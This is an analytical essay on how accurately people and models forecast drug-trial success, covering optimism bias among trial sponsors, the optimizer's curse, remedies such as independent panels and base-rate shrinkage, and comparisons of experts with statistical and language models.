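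Shared errors also weaken the winner's curse. If all ten programs target the same protein, a mistaken belief about that protein raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the overshoot for ten equal programs falls from 15 points to about 11.

The curse applies to a drug's estimated value as well as its PoS. Gary Summers, in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019), used simulations with unbiased but imprecise forecasts to estimate that companies overvalue the programs they send to phase 3 by 25% to 45%. His figure depends on assumptions about profits and forecasting errors. It also combines the PoS with forecast sales, which are very hard to predict years in advance, so the PoS alone could be inflated much less.

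### The survey of principal investigators

The most direct evidence that people forecast their own trials too favourably comes from Benjamin and colleagues. Between September 2013 and April 2017, they searched ClinicalTrials.gov every month for newly registered trials that had not begun recruiting. They emailed the principal investigators and asked for separate probabilities that the trial would produce a statistically significant result on its primary endpoint, recruit the planned number of patients, and finish by the planned date. The survey took at most five minutes and was unpaid.

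Of the 4,443 investigators invited, 740 replied. By June 2019, 104 of their trials had results for the primary endpoint. More trials had finished recruiting or missed their planned date, so the samples for those two events are larger.

| | Primary endpoint | Full recruitment | On-time completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
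| Share in which it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score of the historical base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The investigators' forecasts for the primary endpoint were no better than always saying 50%. Twenty-three of the 104 investigators gave their own trial at least a 90% chance of success. Benjamin and colleagues point out that investigators should rarely go above 80% for a trial designed with 80% power, even if they expect the treatment to work as well as the trial's designers assumed.

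The forecasters' ranking of trials was much better than their probabilities, although with 104 trials the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. Because inflated probabilities leave the ranking intact, an analyst can correct them afterwards. The forecasts were too high by 0.163 on average, which adds the square of that error, 0.027, to the Brier score. Subtracting 16 percentage points from every forecast would therefore lower the score to about 0.22. Based on the miscalibration that Benjamin and colleagues measured, a perfect correction at every level of forecast would lower it to about 0.19. This is a best case because the correction is derived from and tested on the same trials.

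The forecasts of completion dates can't be repaired in this way. Their AUC was 0.55, so an investigator who said 90% was hardly more likely to finish on time than one who said 50%. The best correction would replace nearly every forecast with the low base rate.

The survey doesn't show whether optimism or self-interest inflated the forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some investigators may have expressed confidence despite private doubts. Selection could also account for the gap on the primary endpoint. Suppose an investigator has three equally good ideas for a trial, honestly estimates each one's chance of success with errors of about 20 points, and runs the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will be about 17 points too high on average, close to the 16-point gap in the survey. Selection is a poor explanation for the 59-point gap on timing, though, since few people choose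 a trial because they expect it to run on time. Psychologists call the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take the planning fallacy.

The response rate was low, and the investigators who didn't respond might have forecast better or worse. A larger problem is that the survey doesn't measure how well drug company teams forecast. Only 15 of the 104 trials had a purely commercial sponsor, and another eight had both commercial and non-commercial sponsors. Only 15 trials tested a drug that the FDA had not yet approved. The rest tested approved drugs or treatments that don't need FDA approval, including supplements and behavioural programs. Most of these investigators probably had less private data than a company team, and less money at stake.

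### Small companies and weak drugs

Companies rarely publish their forecasts, so the evidence about them mostly concerns which drugs they carried forward. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered phase 1 between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which they defined as having revenues below $30 million. The early-stage companies usually had no more than one or two drugs in development.

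They start from a simple model of the decision to begin phase 2. A company that cares only about money should go ahead if

$$p\,X - I \ge A$$

where $p$ is the probability that phase 2 succeeds, $X$ the value of the drug if it does, $I$ the cost of the trial and $A$ what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Suppose phase 2 costs $25 million, success is worth $100 million and the drug would fetch $5 million today. The company should go ahead if $p$ is at least 30%. But the managers of a one-drug company may lose their jobs if they stop. If keeping the project alive is worth $10 million to them, they will go ahead at 20%.

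The model predicts that early-stage companies will start more phase 2 trials and get worse results from them, which is what Guedj and Scharfstein found.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 drugs that entered phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% |
| Phase 2 patients whose tumours shrank | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| Of the drugs that entered phase 2 within two years: | | |
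| Entered phase 3 within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% |
| Won FDA approval | 28.6% | 8.5% |

The gap in tumour response is the weakest of these results. Among trials that began within two years of phase 1, it was 4.4 points and not statistically significant, though it grew to 5.9 points with controls for other differences. The early-stage companies with the most cash did worst. They took 75.6% of their phase 1 drugs into phase 2, and only one of those 31 drugs reached phase 3. Companies short of cash had to persuade outside investors to pay for the phase 2 trial, which may have stopped some of the weakest projects.

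A small company could reasonably accept worse odds on a drug that would be more valuable if it succeeded. But Guedj and Scharfstein found that the early-stage companies' drugs were no more novel than the others and had lower sales, though only seven reached the market. The small companies may also have had weaker drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 projects from 1980 to 1994, found established companies more innovative even after allowing for how companies choose which compounds to test. But if weaker drugs were the only difference, small companies should have started fewer phase 2 trials, and they started more.

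These results show that small companies set a lower bar for going ahead, but not that their forecasts were inflated. Managers who honestly estimate a 20% chance of success but want to keep their jobs make the same decision as managers who wrongly believe the chance is 30%. Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge this, saying that the private benefit in their model can also stand for over-optimism. Whichever explanation is right, managers who gain from going ahead at 20% have a reason to tell shareholders that the chance is 30%.

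In *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020) argue that start-up owners often intend to sell to a larger company, which makes it rational for them to play down the risks and overstate the value. Their argument is based on economic reasoning, and they don't measure the effect.

Findings differ on whether company size itself affects success. EFPIA's *R&D productivity* (2014), from the European drug industry's federation, summarises an analysis of 842 drug molecules from 416 companies that found no link between the two. The factor most strongly correlated with success was a high rate of stopping projects before phase 2. This could mean willingness to stop improves results, but a company with many good candidates can also more easily drop the doubtful ones.

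### Truth-seeking and progression-seeking

Large companies have their own reasons to keep weak projects going. In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argue that the main obstacles to stopping projects early are behavioural, cultural and organisational rather than technical. They distinguish truth-seeking teams, which want to find out whether a drug works, from progression-seeking teams, which want to get it to the next stage.

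In The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*, Dennis Lendrem, one of the authors, describes a 1990 meeting about whether to apply for permission to test a new drug in people. The data did not look great, and he wanted either to drop the project or to run another toxicity study. Others wanted to apply immediately, because another study would cause delay and might produce more bad results. The company also had a quota of applications to file that year. A team can keep its forecast high without stating a false number, by not running a study that might lower it.

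Lendrem also blames the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing a project because of the money already spent on it. Targets can then turn personal reluctance to stop into company policy. Shaywitz (2024) reports in *What If You Can't Pick Winners in R&D?* that Daniel Skovronsky, head of research at Eli Lilly, has said Lilly and other companies used to advance programs with shaky data because the drugs would fill a commercial need. These programs generally failed later, in more expensive trials.

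In 2011 AstraZeneca tried to change its culture by reorganising its research around five questions about each drug, including whether it had the right target and the right patients, and by encouraging staff to seek the truth. The share of drug candidates that went on to complete phase 3 successfully rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) cautions that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets and tested safety, so more honest forecasts may explain little of the improvement.

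### The case for conviction

Some drug developers think optimism is necessary. Shaywitz argues that nobody can reliably pick winners, and that a project has a chance only if its leaders are convinced they can make it work. Several of the most successful drugs had to overcome deep scepticism inside large companies. When Merck bought Schering-Plough, it did not know it was acquiring pembrolizumab, which became its leading cancer drug. A Chinese commentary on Peck and colleagues' article, reposted by the forum user ipsvirus (2015) in *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, makes a similar objection. Its writer recalls that the first animal model for statins showed no effect and that Prozac failed its first phase 2 trial, and thinks a policy of stopping projects early would have killed many great drugs.

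These examples come only from drugs that eventually succeeded. Teams behind failed drugs were often just as convinced, and Shaywitz himself warns against drawing lessons from successes alone. A low early forecast for a drug that later succeeded was not necessarily a mistake, since one in ten drugs with a 10% chance should succeed.

A team's belief in its drug could still raise the drug's true chance of success. Committed developers may look longer for the right dose or the right patients, which Shaywitz says can decide whether a drug succeeds. This applies mainly early in development. Once a blinded phase 3 trial has a fixed dose, endpoint and patient population, enthusiasm can speed up recruitment but can do little to change how well the drug works. Even if commitment raises a drug's chance of success from 30% to 35%, a forecast of 60% is still 25 points too high.

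Another defence of optimism is that it gets projects started. *Schadenfreude versus optimism in drug development* quotes Herb Boyer, a founder of the biotechnology company Genentech, who said that he and his colleagues might have thought twice if they had known about the problems ahead. Society may benefit from such people, but that doesn't make their estimates accurate. An ambitious project also doesn't need a high PoS to be worth funding. A $50 million trial with a 10% chance of producing a drug worth $1 billion has an expected gain of $50 million. A company can fund it on an honest estimate of 10%, and the team can still work on it as if it were certain to succeed.

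### Remedies

An independent panel is the obvious remedy for sponsor bias, because its members don't lose their jobs if the project ends. They may know less than the team, so the company has to give them its private data. Panel members who are employees still share the company's interest in good news. Independence also doesn't correct optimism shared by a whole field. Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neurologists working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts, and experts in general gave overconfident forecasts. Eli Lilly has long used independent review, and its record is one of the few company records that outsiders can examine.

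Panels also introduce their own errors. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* found that panels evaluating research projects were less likely to fund a project if they had funded the one before it. That is a reason to collect panel members' probabilities privately, before they discuss funding.

Another way to reduce bias is to change who owns the project. Timmerman Report's *You have chosen poorly* (2023) describes how the investor David Grainger tries to avoid the biases of large companies by developing each drug strictly separately. This is in tension with Guedj and Scharfstein's findings, since managers with only one drug had the strongest reason to continue development. It could work if someone with other drugs to fund decides whether to stop.

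Starting from the base rate helps against both optimism and the optimizer's curse. In interviews at 11 organisations for *A qualitative exploration of early assessment of innovative medical technologies*, staff described countering optimism with historical success rates, a devil's advocate or deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Pessimistic assumptions are the worst of these methods because they replace an overestimate with an underestimate, also of unknown size.

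Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. In the simplest case, this is a weighted average:

$$\text{adjusted PoS} = w \times \text{estimate} + (1-w) \times \text{base rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true chances among comparable programs, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. Suppose the base rate is 30%, $\tau$ is 10 points and $\sigma$ is 15 points. Then $w$ is 0.31, and an estimate of 60% becomes 39%. In the example of ten identical programs, $\tau$ is zero and every estimate becomes 50%.

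The adjustment can also change which program ranks first. With the same base rate and $\tau$, a program estimated at 50% with an error of 5 points falls to 46%, while a less studied one estimated at 55% with an error of 20 points falls to 35%. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst can get the two distributions. A company can estimate them from its own past forecasts and results if it has kept enough records. The formula also assumes that the errors average zero, so the analyst has to remove any general inflation first.

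Scoring forecasts supplies this record and discourages deliberate overstatement. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 40% expects a Brier score of 0.24 if they report 40%, and a worse score of 0.28 if they report 60%. That penalty is tiny compared with losing a project, unless managers look at the scores. GSK now expects its early-stage teams to present a probability of pharmacological success, the chance that a drug will act on its target as intended. According to *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)*, it was not yet known whether drugs with high probabilities do better.

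A company needs many trial results to measure how optimistic its teams are. If its forecasts are 16 points too high, as in the investigators' survey, it needs about 40 results before the gap is twice its standard error. A project leader may see only a few phase 3 results in a career, so the company can usually correct the forecasts of its teams as a group but not those of each leader. The company also never learns how the programs it dropped would have turned out. It tends to keep programs whose estimates are too high by chance (the optimizer's curse), so even honest teams will look optimistic in the record. If an analyst subtracts this inflation from every new estimate before the company has chosen among them, the estimates for ordinary programs will be too low.

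When teams inflate their estimates to win a budget, the remedy is to separate the estimate from the budget decision. *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) shows why a team might be tempted to do this. Staff at a large drug company scored 12 proposals on five qualities, including transformational potential and feasibility, and then divided 100 imaginary dollars among the four proposals in each session. They gave less to proposals with a mix of very high and very low scores than to evenly rated ones with the same average, although the program was meant to find ambitious ideas. A team with a brilliant but risky project therefore gains by hiding the risk. The study has no data on how the projects turned out, so the cautious allocations may have been sensible.

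Separating the estimate from the funding decision means that people who don't control the money record the probability before the funding discussion, and that the team's pay doesn't depend on the drug reaching the next phase. Peck and colleagues recommend rewarding good decisions instead of good outcomes and dropping progression targets. The separation can't be complete, because a team knows that someone will eventually use its estimate to allocate money. It also doesn't prevent a committee from funding an unlikely drug for commercial reasons, as Skovronsky says Lilly used to do. But if the committee approved a trial with a recorded estimate of 20%, nobody can later blame the trial's failure on the forecast.

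## How experts and models compare in accuracy

A project team's private data should improve its forecasts, although the team's desire for the trial to succeed should make them less accurate. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to collect forecasts before the results are known and score them afterwards.

### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas at least since Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person studies a case and combines the information in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it with fixed weights. Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons and found hardly any in which the clinicians were clearly better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues meta-analyzed the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had discussed. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average,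 and the clinicians' experience made little difference.

Formulas do well partly because they always give the same forecast from the same facts, while an expert may say 50% on Monday and 30% on Thursday. If an expert's forecasts vary at random by about 20 points around a sound judgement, this adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the Brier score. That would cancel the whole gain from knowing which programs have a 60% chance of success and which have 20%.

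In a public contest to predict how quickly patients with the nerve disease ALS would decline, the two best algorithms also did better than ALS clinicians. The contest used records of 1,822 drug trial participants.

These results don't settle the question for drug programs, because they mostly concern who is better at combining a given set of facts. A company's experts have facts that a text-based predictor lacks. Clinicians in some of the 136 studies also had extra information, and they did relatively worse when it included an interview, but a company's unpublished trial data are probably better evidence than an interview. The formulas in those studies typically used a few predictors that researchers already had reason to think mattered. A text-based predictor is instead fitted to thousands of words, often with labels estimated by an algorithm, so it may be easier for experts to beat than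 those formulas were.

An expert panel could be more accurate than a model trained on registry entries but less accurate than a simple formula that used the same dossier as the panel.

### Oncologists forecasting cancer trials

Experts who don't work on a trial know the field but have little reason to inflate their forecasts. Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University and his colleagues asked 137 oncologists to forecast randomised trials that had not yet reported. Each forecast five trials in their own specialty (lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer), about 15 trials in all. On average, they gave the trials a 34% chance of meeting their primary endpoint, and 40% did. As a group, these experts were slightly too pessimistic, whereas the principal investigators who forecast their own trials were too optimistic by 16 percentage points.

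Their forecasts were poor all the same. The average Brier score was 0.29, which is better than the 0.33 from picking probabilities at random but worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. An algorithm trained on base rates scored 0.19. (A single constant forecast can't score below 0.24 if 40% of trials succeed, so the algorithm presumably used different rates for different kinds of trial.)

The oncologists did badly because they could barely tell which trials would succeed, with an AUC of 0.52 compared with 0.50 for guessing. If they had all given every trial the group's average forecast of 34%, their Brier score would have been about 0.24, which is better than their actual score. The distinctions they drew between trials therefore made their forecasts worse.

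In an interview with The ASCO Post, *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, Kimmelman said that better incentives for accuracy might have changed the results. He also mentioned another study, still being written up, in which oncologists had shown surprisingly high skill. This was probably *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 148 experts in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma and gave a random half of them a short training module. The trained half first forecast five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then forecast ongoing trials.

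| | Kimmelman's 137 oncologists | Doussau and colleagues, no training | Doussau and colleagues, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | about 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Average Brier score | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The training made no significant difference, perhaps because five results are too few to learn from. Both groups did clearly better than a constant forecast of 50%, but they would beat a constant forecast at the true success rate only if that rate were between about 31% and 69%.

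These two studies seem to contradict each other, but both are small. Doussau and colleagues collected 1,217 forecasts, but these cover only 25 outcomes, so one trial with a result nobody expected makes dozens of forecasts wrong. With 15 trials and six successes, a forecaster without any skill will often get an AUC as low as 0.35 or as high as 0.65. With 25 trials and ten successes, the measured AUC of a forecaster whose true AUC is 0.70 will often be off by 0.1. The gap between 0.52 and 0.70 could therefore be due to which trials the researchers happened to pick.

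Randomised trials are also supposed to be hard to forecast. Kimmelman explains in the interview that, under the principle of clinical equipoise, doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if the expert community is uncertain which treatment is better. If experts are confident that a drug is useless, the trial should not go ahead, so their forecast can't be scored. This removes many of the cases on which experts would have done best, and means that a model tested on the same trials might not do much better than the experts.

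### Neurologists and trial insiders

*Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020) allows a rough comparison between experts inside and outside a trial. The researchers recruited 71 neurology experts and chose three large trials due to close within six months, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS. The experts forecast the outcomes in the treatment and placebo groups, not just whether each trial would succeed.

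The researchers graded these forecasts with an ordered Brier score, which is meant for outcomes in ranked categories and penalises forecasts more the further they are from the actual result. The scores below can be compared with the score of a noncommittal forecast for the same trial, but not with the ordinary Brier scores in the cancer studies.

| Trial | Experts' combined forecast | Noncommittal forecast |
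|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.340 | 0.185 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| ALS | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The combined forecast never beat the noncommittal one, and only 18% of the individual experts did. The experts also gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true result, but more than half of the experts gave ranges that did not contain it.

Coinvestigators on the trials were about as accurate as independent experts. Perhaps they knew nothing useful that the others didn't, or perhaps optimism cancelled out the benefit of what they knew. A company's own team may still have an advantage, because coinvestigators on a blinded trial don't know who is getting the drug and may never have seen the sponsor's earlier data. Three trials are also too few to detect anything but a very large advantage.

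### Specialists forecasting replications

Specialist knowledge can make forecasts worse even when the experts have no stake in the result. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers about six attempts by other laboratories to repeat published mouse experiments. On average, the researchers gave a replication a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant effect again and a 50% chance of finding one of the original size. Five replications had reported results by the time the paper was published, and none had found either.

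The researchers' average Brier score was 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for effect size, or 0.40 overall. The drug company Amgen had already failed to reproduce 89% of the preclinical cancer studies it tried. If the researchers had used that record to forecast an 11% chance of success for each replication, they would have scored much better, at 0.01.

Researchers forecast significance somewhat less accurately in their own specialty (Brier score 0.61) than in other areas (0.52), though this difference could be due to chance. More confident researchers were also less accurate. Those with a high h-index, a measure of how often other scientists cite someone's papers, did better. A comparison group of 58 students and trainees did worse than the experts on significance but about as well on effect size.

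Because every replication failed, these comparisons measure only how pessimistic the forecasters were. Someone who doubted everything would have scored nearly perfectly, and the study can't show whether anyone could tell a sound experiment from an unsound one. Replications can also fail for reasons unrelated to the original finding. Observers considered two of the five replications uninterpretable, and critics thought the laboratories had followed their protocols too rigidly. The experts may have judged the biology correctly but underestimated how hard it is to repeat an experiment.

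### What averaging adds

*Predicting clinical trial results* (Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin, 2023) reviews five studies of trial forecasting. It concludes that individual experts are often uninformative, but that expert forecasts often contain a "signal" about whether a trial will succeed, especially when averaged.

An average can score better even if there is no signal in it. Suppose $n$ experts give the forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for one trial, with average $\bar p$, and the outcome is $o$. Then

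$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2 = (\bar p-o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the experts' average Brier score. On the right, the first term is the Brier score of their averaged forecast, and the last term is the variance of their forecasts. Because variance can't be negative, the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the experts do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

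If half the experts forecast 70% and the other half 30%, one half will have a Brier score of 0.09 and the other 0.49, whatever happens, for an average of 0.29. Their averaged forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score of Kimmelman's 137 oncologists likewise fell from 0.29 to 0.25 when the researchers combined their forecasts. The combined forecasts had an AUC of only 0.43, which is no better than guessing. So averaging removed the noise from the oncologists' disagreements, but there was no sign of useful information in the result.

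Averaging forecasts improves accuracy much more when experts make different mistakes. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments, such as payments, would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. That can only happen if the individual errors are mostly in different directions and cancel out.

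Experts in one disease read the same papers and hear the same talks, so they probably make similar errors. In the stroke trial, the neurologists' combined forecast had nearly twice the error of a noncommittal forecast, and a larger panel of similar experts would probably have made the same mistake.

### Eli Lilly's record

None of these experts had access to a company's full internal data, and most of them forecast only a few trials. Eli Lilly's probability assessment panel differs in both respects. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) evaluates 26 years of the panel's forecasts. Andersen created the panel and Persinger now leads it. A record this long could show how well structured judgement works inside a company, where it matters most.

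The accuracy figures are not freely available, however. The article's public abstract is one sentence with no numbers, and the full text is in the International Institute of Forecasters' *FORESIGHT Issue 76*, which costs $45. *Toward Superforecasting*, a page by the consultancy SDG about a talk by Persinger and Andersen, says the team kept meticulous records and compared them with actual outcomes over 20 years. It calls the results "head-and-shoulders above" those of most business forecasters but gives no figures either. SDG's praise is weak evidence because it used the same event to propose its own design for forecasting panels.

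Even a good overall score for such a panel could be misleading, because drug programs' chances of success vary widely by stage, from 28% in phase 2 to 92% at regulatory review, according to Norstella's industry figures. Suppose a panel assesses equal numbers of programs in each of the three phases and at regulatory review, and gives each program the industry rate for its stage. If those rates hold for the company, the panel will have a Brier score of about 0.19, an AUC of 0.75 and perfectly calibrated forecasts without knowing anything about any particular drug.

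A forecasting record like Lilly's is informative only if the company scores each stage separately and compares the panel with the base rate for that stage. Comparing the panel's forecasts with those of the project teams would also show how much an independent panel improves on them.

### AUCs from different trials

The investigators surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues had an AUC of 0.76 on their own trials, compared with 0.65 for HINT in phase 2 and 0.73 for Doane's neuroscience model. These figures don't show that the investigators forecast better than the models, because an AUC also depends on the trials being forecast. The AUC of Doane's model ranged from 0.84 in phase 1 to 0.64 in phase 3, a difference larger than the investigators' lead over either model.

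An invented example shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In the varied set, half the trials have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance. In the uniform set, half have a 50% chance and half have a 30% chance. The model always assigns a trial to the correct half, and the expert does so 90% of the time.

| | AUC on the varied set | AUC on the uniform set |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.80 | 0.60 |
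| Expert | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The model is better than the expert on both sets. But if one research group tested the expert on the varied set and another tested the model on the uniform set, they would publish scores of 0.74 for the expert and 0.60 for the model, and readers would think the expert was much better.

The investigators' trials tested supplements and behavioural programs as well as drugs, and some kinds of trial may succeed much more often than others. The investigators forecast results on the primary endpoint, whereas Doane's model predicted a label assigned by an algorithm and the Novartis contestants predicted approval.

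The AUC may also understate the investigators' accuracy. Each investigator predicted the outcome of only one trial, so the AUC compares forecasts from 104 different people. If a cautious investigator gives a good drug a 50% chance and a confident one gives a poor drug 70%, the ranking error reflects their temperaments rather than what they know about the drugs. A model doesn't have this problem because it scores every trial on the same scale.

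Even setting this aside, the margin of error around the investigators' AUC runs from 0.65 to 0.85, which includes most published results for models.

### Experts and models on the same trials

A fair test needs an expert and a model to forecast the same event for the same trials, with neither having later information than the other. Such tests seem to be rare. In the cancer and investigator studies, the researchers scored an algorithm on the same trials as the experts, but it used only base rates. It beat the 137 oncologists and tied with the investigators on the primary endpoint. In the Novartis contest, people built models but did not submit forecasts themselves, and the published CT Open results cover only models.

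*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* compared predictions of whether individual patients with advanced cancer would die within three months. Between December 2019 and August 2021, the researchers collected 3,099 pairs of predictions for 2,041 patients. Neither the oncologists nor the model had access to the other's predictions, and each model prediction came from the 30 days before the oncologist's. Because the oncologists answered only yes or no, the researchers converted the model's scores to yes or no, using a cut-off at which the model identified the same share of deaths as the oncologists did. They then compared how often each side's predictions of death were correct.

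A company could copy most of this design for its own trials. It would need to ask the experts for probabilities instead of a yes or no, because converting the model's forecasts to yes-or-no answers loses much of their information. It would also need to record both forecasts on the same day, before anyone had seen results, and agree beforehand on what counted as success.

The main obstacle is the number of trials. Suppose an expert gives a trial 60% and a model gives it 40%. Whichever is closer to the outcome scores 0.16 and the other scores 0.36, a difference of 0.20. If their forecasts usually differ by that much, the comparison swings by about 0.2 in one direction or the other on every trial. To detect a true average advantage of 0.02, at twice its standard error, would take about

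$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2 = 400 \text{ trials}$$

Forecasting 400 trials with structured workshops would take about 8,000 hours of expert time. A five-minute survey like the one for investigators would take about 33 hours, but it would test quick guesses rather than structured judgement. Large companies could avoid most of this work because they already have records of past forecasts. They could run a model on the same programs, using only documents from before each forecast. The model's training data would also have to exclude the trial results.

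### Language models against skilled forecasters

Researchers have compared people and models on the same questions more often outside medicine, using forecasting websites where the public estimates the chances of news events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 language models on 464 questions from one such site, Metaculus. The questions dated from July to December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and covered subjects such as elections, inflation and sport. For each question, each model received summaries of up to 30 news articles and made five forecasts, which Lu combined.

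| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 |

Lu reports that the best models seemed to do better than the human crowd but significantly worse than experts. The evidence for the comparison with experts is stronger. The crowd's score of 0.149 comes from an earlier study with different questions, and in another study, with its own questions, the crowd scored 0.121, which would beat every model in the table. Lu acknowledges that such scores aren't directly comparable. The experts, however, answered some of the same questions as the models. Metaculus paid people who had done well in its earlier tournaments to forecast 157 of the questions from July to September and 41 of the later ones.

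The newest model Lu tested came out in June 2025. Models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable, so these scores don't reflect their accuracy. Lu calculated that language models would match the best human forecasters on such questions before May 2027 if progress continued linearly.

A model that forecasts news events well won't necessarily forecast trials well. Lu's questions were resolved after an average of 38 days, while a phase 3 trial takes years. The models did well on the 31 health and biology questions, where o3 scored 0.092 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.082. But one of those questions was whether more than 80% of the flu samples sequenced in the United States that season would be influenza A. A forecaster can answer it largely by looking at the latest surveillance reports, and no such reports exist for a blinded trial.

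Metaculus picked its experts for their past accuracy, while Kimmelman's group picked oncologists for their knowledge of cancer. An oncologist may know a great deal about a drug but have no practice in turning that knowledge into probabilities. So the oncologists' poor scores don't show how well doctors with a proven forecasting record would do.

The models and the people on Metaculus both worked from public information, as independent oncologists mostly do when they forecast someone else's trial. If models become better than skilled people at weighing public evidence, independent experts will have little to add to a trial forecast. A company's own experts could still have an advantage from seeing unpublished data, but only until the company gives that data to a model.

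## Language models that read the program's own evidence

Besides a trial's registry entry, a company can give a language model the dossier it would prepare for an expert panel, with unpublished results from earlier trials, dose-response and safety data, animal studies, rival drugs' results and the plan for the next trial. This would supply two of the four kinds of missing fact: those that are public but outside the registry, and those that the company recorded but never published. Experts would then have to contribute something other than access to documents.

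An analyst can put the same questions to the model as to a panel, asking for either the probability of success or a distribution for the drug's effect, from which the analyst computes the assurance. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) takes such distributions from language models, but uses them to analyse trials with fewer patients, not to forecast success. In CT Open, giving the models similar past trials improved their answers only slightly. Those were mostly trials of other drugs, so the result doesn't show how much a program's own data would help.

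### Weighing laboratory evidence

A dossier helps only if the model can judge how far each result should move the forecast. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, an October study, tested this in three areas of biology. None of them involves clinical trials. The hypotheses were:

- that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells
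- that a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow
- that a genetic variant influences a human trait in a stated direction.

For each hypothesis, the model read up to 16 short summaries of other experiments. Some were closely related, such as a test of the same drug's effect on the same gene in different cells, and others were deliberately irrelevant. The model then stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers scored this probability against the result of the experiment that had tested the hypothesis directly, which they had kept out of the evidence. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were true.

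| | AUC | Brier score | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, as released | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3, trained to state probabilities | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3, trained as a classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

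A model's Brier score here is roughly 0.25, the score from always saying 50%, plus the calibration penalty and minus the discrimination credit shown in the last two columns. Claude's penalty of 0.079 exceeded its credit of 0.050, so it did worse than always saying 50%. Its probabilities were generally too low, and differed from the observed frequencies by 24 percentage points on average. Perfect recalibration would lower its score to about 0.20.

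The models' poor calibration may be partly due to the test. In the raw data, drugs significantly change a gene's activity in only about 9% of measurements, and cells need a given gene in about 10% of cases. A model that started from these rates would be too pessimistic about a test set in which half the hypotheses are true. Consistent with this, Claude was much better calibrated on the genetic variants, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. A model forecasting a drug trial would likewise need the right base rate for the trial's phase and definition of success.

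Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3, a model with public weights, on 96,000 hypotheses with known answers. In one version, the model stated a probability and received a reward of one minus the squared error. Another version replaced the model's text output with a single score and trained it on log loss, as Doane did with BioBERT. Training removed nearly all of the calibration penalty and also improved the ranking. (Some test answers had appeared as evidence in the training data, but removing those cases changed the average Brier scores by at most 0.005.)

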